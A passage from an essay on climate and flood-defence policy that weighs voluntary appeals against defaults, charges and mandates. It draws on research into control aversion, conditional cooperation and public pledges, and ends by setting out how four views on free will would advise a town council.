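Belief is also a poor predictor of effort. In the comparison group, conservatives believed in climate change less than liberals did (74 compared with 81) but completed about as many pages of the tree-planting task (5.1 compared with 5.0). *Bridging the Green Gap*, a summary of the same research, reports that several messages that strengthened conservatives' beliefs or policy support made them do less of the task. A council therefore can't assume that residents who come to agree with it will help with flood defences.

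The policies open to the council differ in how much they need from a discouraged resident:

| Policy | Example | What a discouraged resident probably does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary appeal | Ask each household for $1,000 | Keeps the money | Needs continuing enthusiasm |
| Default | Add $1,000 to each tax bill unless the household opts out | Pays by doing nothing | Can look like a trick |
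| Price | Charge for paved gardens, which send rain into the river | Digs up the paving to save money | Hits poor households hardest |
| Mandate | Require every household to pay | Pays to avoid a penalty | Can cause resentment |

If one household in ten gives up, a voluntary appeal that would have raised $10 million raises $9 million. The other three policies need enough support to pass and survive the next election, but they don't need every resident to stay hopeful. These policies can still fail for other reasons. Stechemesser, Menicacci and colleagues (2024) examined 1,500 climate policies introduced by 41 countries since 1998 and identified only 63 interventions that led to large cuts in emissions. Other policies may have had effects too small for their method to detect.

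Voluntary appeals can have some effect. In *Mobilising climate action with moral appeals in a smartphone-based 8-week field experiment*, people who received moral arguments for climate action had a 34% higher rate of civic and political action. This measure included reading about solutions and talking to friends as well as joining campaigns, and the average participant recorded such an action on only 17 of the 56 days. Appeals can also backfire. *Climate action literacy interventions increase commitments to more effective mitigation behaviors* reports that teaching people which lifestyle changes cut emissions most made them more committed to those changes but less committed to collective action such as voting and protesting. This may be because the lessons included no figures on what collective action achieves.

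### How mandates can weaken goodwill

*An empirically based dynamic approach to sustainable climate policy design* (Schmelz and Bowles, 2026) surveyed 3,306 Germans in April 2022 about five climate measures, including giving up cars in city centres and eating less meat. People said how far they agreed with doing each one themselves if the government strongly recommended it, and if the government enforced it. For example, 63% agreed with heating their living room to no more than 21°C when this was voluntary, but only 25% when it was compulsory.

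Schmelz and Bowles call this "control aversion". On average, enforcement reduced agreement 52% more for the climate measures than for COVID-19 measures such as masks and vaccination. People who described themselves as altruistic were more willing to act voluntarily but also more put off by enforcement. A mandate could therefore alienate the residents who would have filled sandbags without one.

The survey measured whether people felt all right about doing something, not whether they would obey or vote for a law requiring it. It also covered daily habits. A compulsory $1,000 charge interferes less with private life than a limit on heating, so it may cause less resentment.

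People who thought a measure worked usually minded enforcement less, though this belief made no difference to resistance to measures on meat and heating. Among those convinced that masks and travel limits worked, enforcement even increased agreement. The strongest predictor of resistance was the feeling that a rule restricted one's freedom. Good alternatives may reduce that feeling. Schmelz and Bowles suggest that Germans accepted limits on short flights more easily because they could take the train. These findings are correlations, and a keen driver who dislikes car bans may decide for that reason that they don't work.

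Two arguments had almost no effect, though the researchers expected them to help: that enforcement would stop other people from shirking, and that cutting emissions is a shared moral duty. Letting residents vote on the charge might work better, since research suggests that people resist a shared policy less when they see it as their own choice.

Schmelz and Bowles also explain how a temporary mandate can succeed despite resentment. In their model, a driver buys an electric car if its cost, minus the value she places on helping the climate, is lower than the cost of a petrol car. Electric cars get cheaper to own as more people buy them, because factories produce more and charging stations spread. Suppose a city bans petrol cars from its centre for a few years, and that the ban halves the value a typical driver places on being green:

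| Stage | Electric car, minus green value | Petrol car | What she buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ban | 130 − 20 = 110 | 100 | Petrol |
| During the ban | 130 − 10 = 120 | 125, including taxis | Electric |
| After the ban, with many electric cars | 95 − 10 = 85 | 100 | Electric |

The ban works here because it raises the cost of petrol cars more than it reduces her goodwill. If it destroyed her goodwill, the electric car would cost her 130 during the ban, and she would keep buying petrol cars.

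Losing faith in voluntary action may even increase support for rules. *Climate policy support as a tool to control others' (but not own) environmental behavior?* (Kukowski, Bernecker and colleagues, 2022) reports two surveys, of 610 and 270 people, in which those who thought others were doing too little for the climate were more supportive of regulation. The first sample was mostly young women, so the result may not hold for everyone. But it makes sense that a resident who expects her neighbours to ignore a voluntary appeal would vote for a mandatory charge.

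### Early results and public pledges

A town can also try to raise morale by giving residents evidence that they can succeed together. The wall may go untested for decades, so the council could start with a street that floods every spring. Residents would see within a year that their money had kept the water out. If Maier and Seligman's revised theory is right, this experience may raise morale more than a leaflet would. But once that street is dry, residents may decide that no more work is needed.

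In *A climate action intervention increases four psychological motivators*, Castiglione, Brick and colleagues (2026) tested a more sustained approach, giving 31 students in the Netherlands six weeks of lessons and activities. The programme increased advocacy, activism and civic participation. These results are promising but preliminary, because the programme included so few students and the comparison group had only 27 people.

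Public pledges address people's doubts about whether their neighbours will contribute. Schmelz and Bowles note that many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute willingly as long as they believe most others will. Suppose that 2,000 households will pledge $1,000 whatever anyone else does, 3,000 more will join once they see 2,000 pledges, and the other 5,000 will join once they see 5,000. The council will get all 10,000 pledges if it publishes a running total, but only 2,000 if it keeps the total secret.

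The same method fails if only 1,900 households pledge at first, because nobody else then joins. The council should approach the keenest households before it publishes anything, but it should not overstate how many have signed. It can also promise to collect the money only if enough households pledge, so that nobody pays for a wall that never gets built. Selfish households could still let others pay, which is an argument for a compulsory charge.

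### What each of the four views would advise

The psychologists who warn about determinism would advise the council to be careful about telling people that free will is an illusion, and to keep holding them responsible for what they do. The council should thank volunteers and let people who shirk know that others mind. Smilansky would also avoid dispelling the illusion of free will.

Philosophers who answer the idle argument would let the school teach determinism, along with the story of the sick man and the doctor. They would also want the council to publish the chance of a flood with and without the wall.

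Free will sceptics would be equally open, but without blaming anyone. They would change costs and defaults first, and if the town had to compel people, they would choose the mildest rule that works. Those who think power over the danger matters most would spend little time on free will and would instead show residents that the wall holds and that their neighbours are paying.

All four views support giving residents both of the engineer's figures, and none supports telling them that a flood is certain whatever they do, unless that is true. All four are also compatible with a compulsory charge, which holds shirkers to account, pays for something that works, requires no judgement about who deserves blame, and reassures residents that others will pay.

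Smilansky and free will sceptics disagree about how openly to discuss free will, and about what to say to a household that can afford $1,000 and refuses to pay. Smilansky would say that the household has behaved badly, while a sceptic would ask why it refused, but both could still support billing it.
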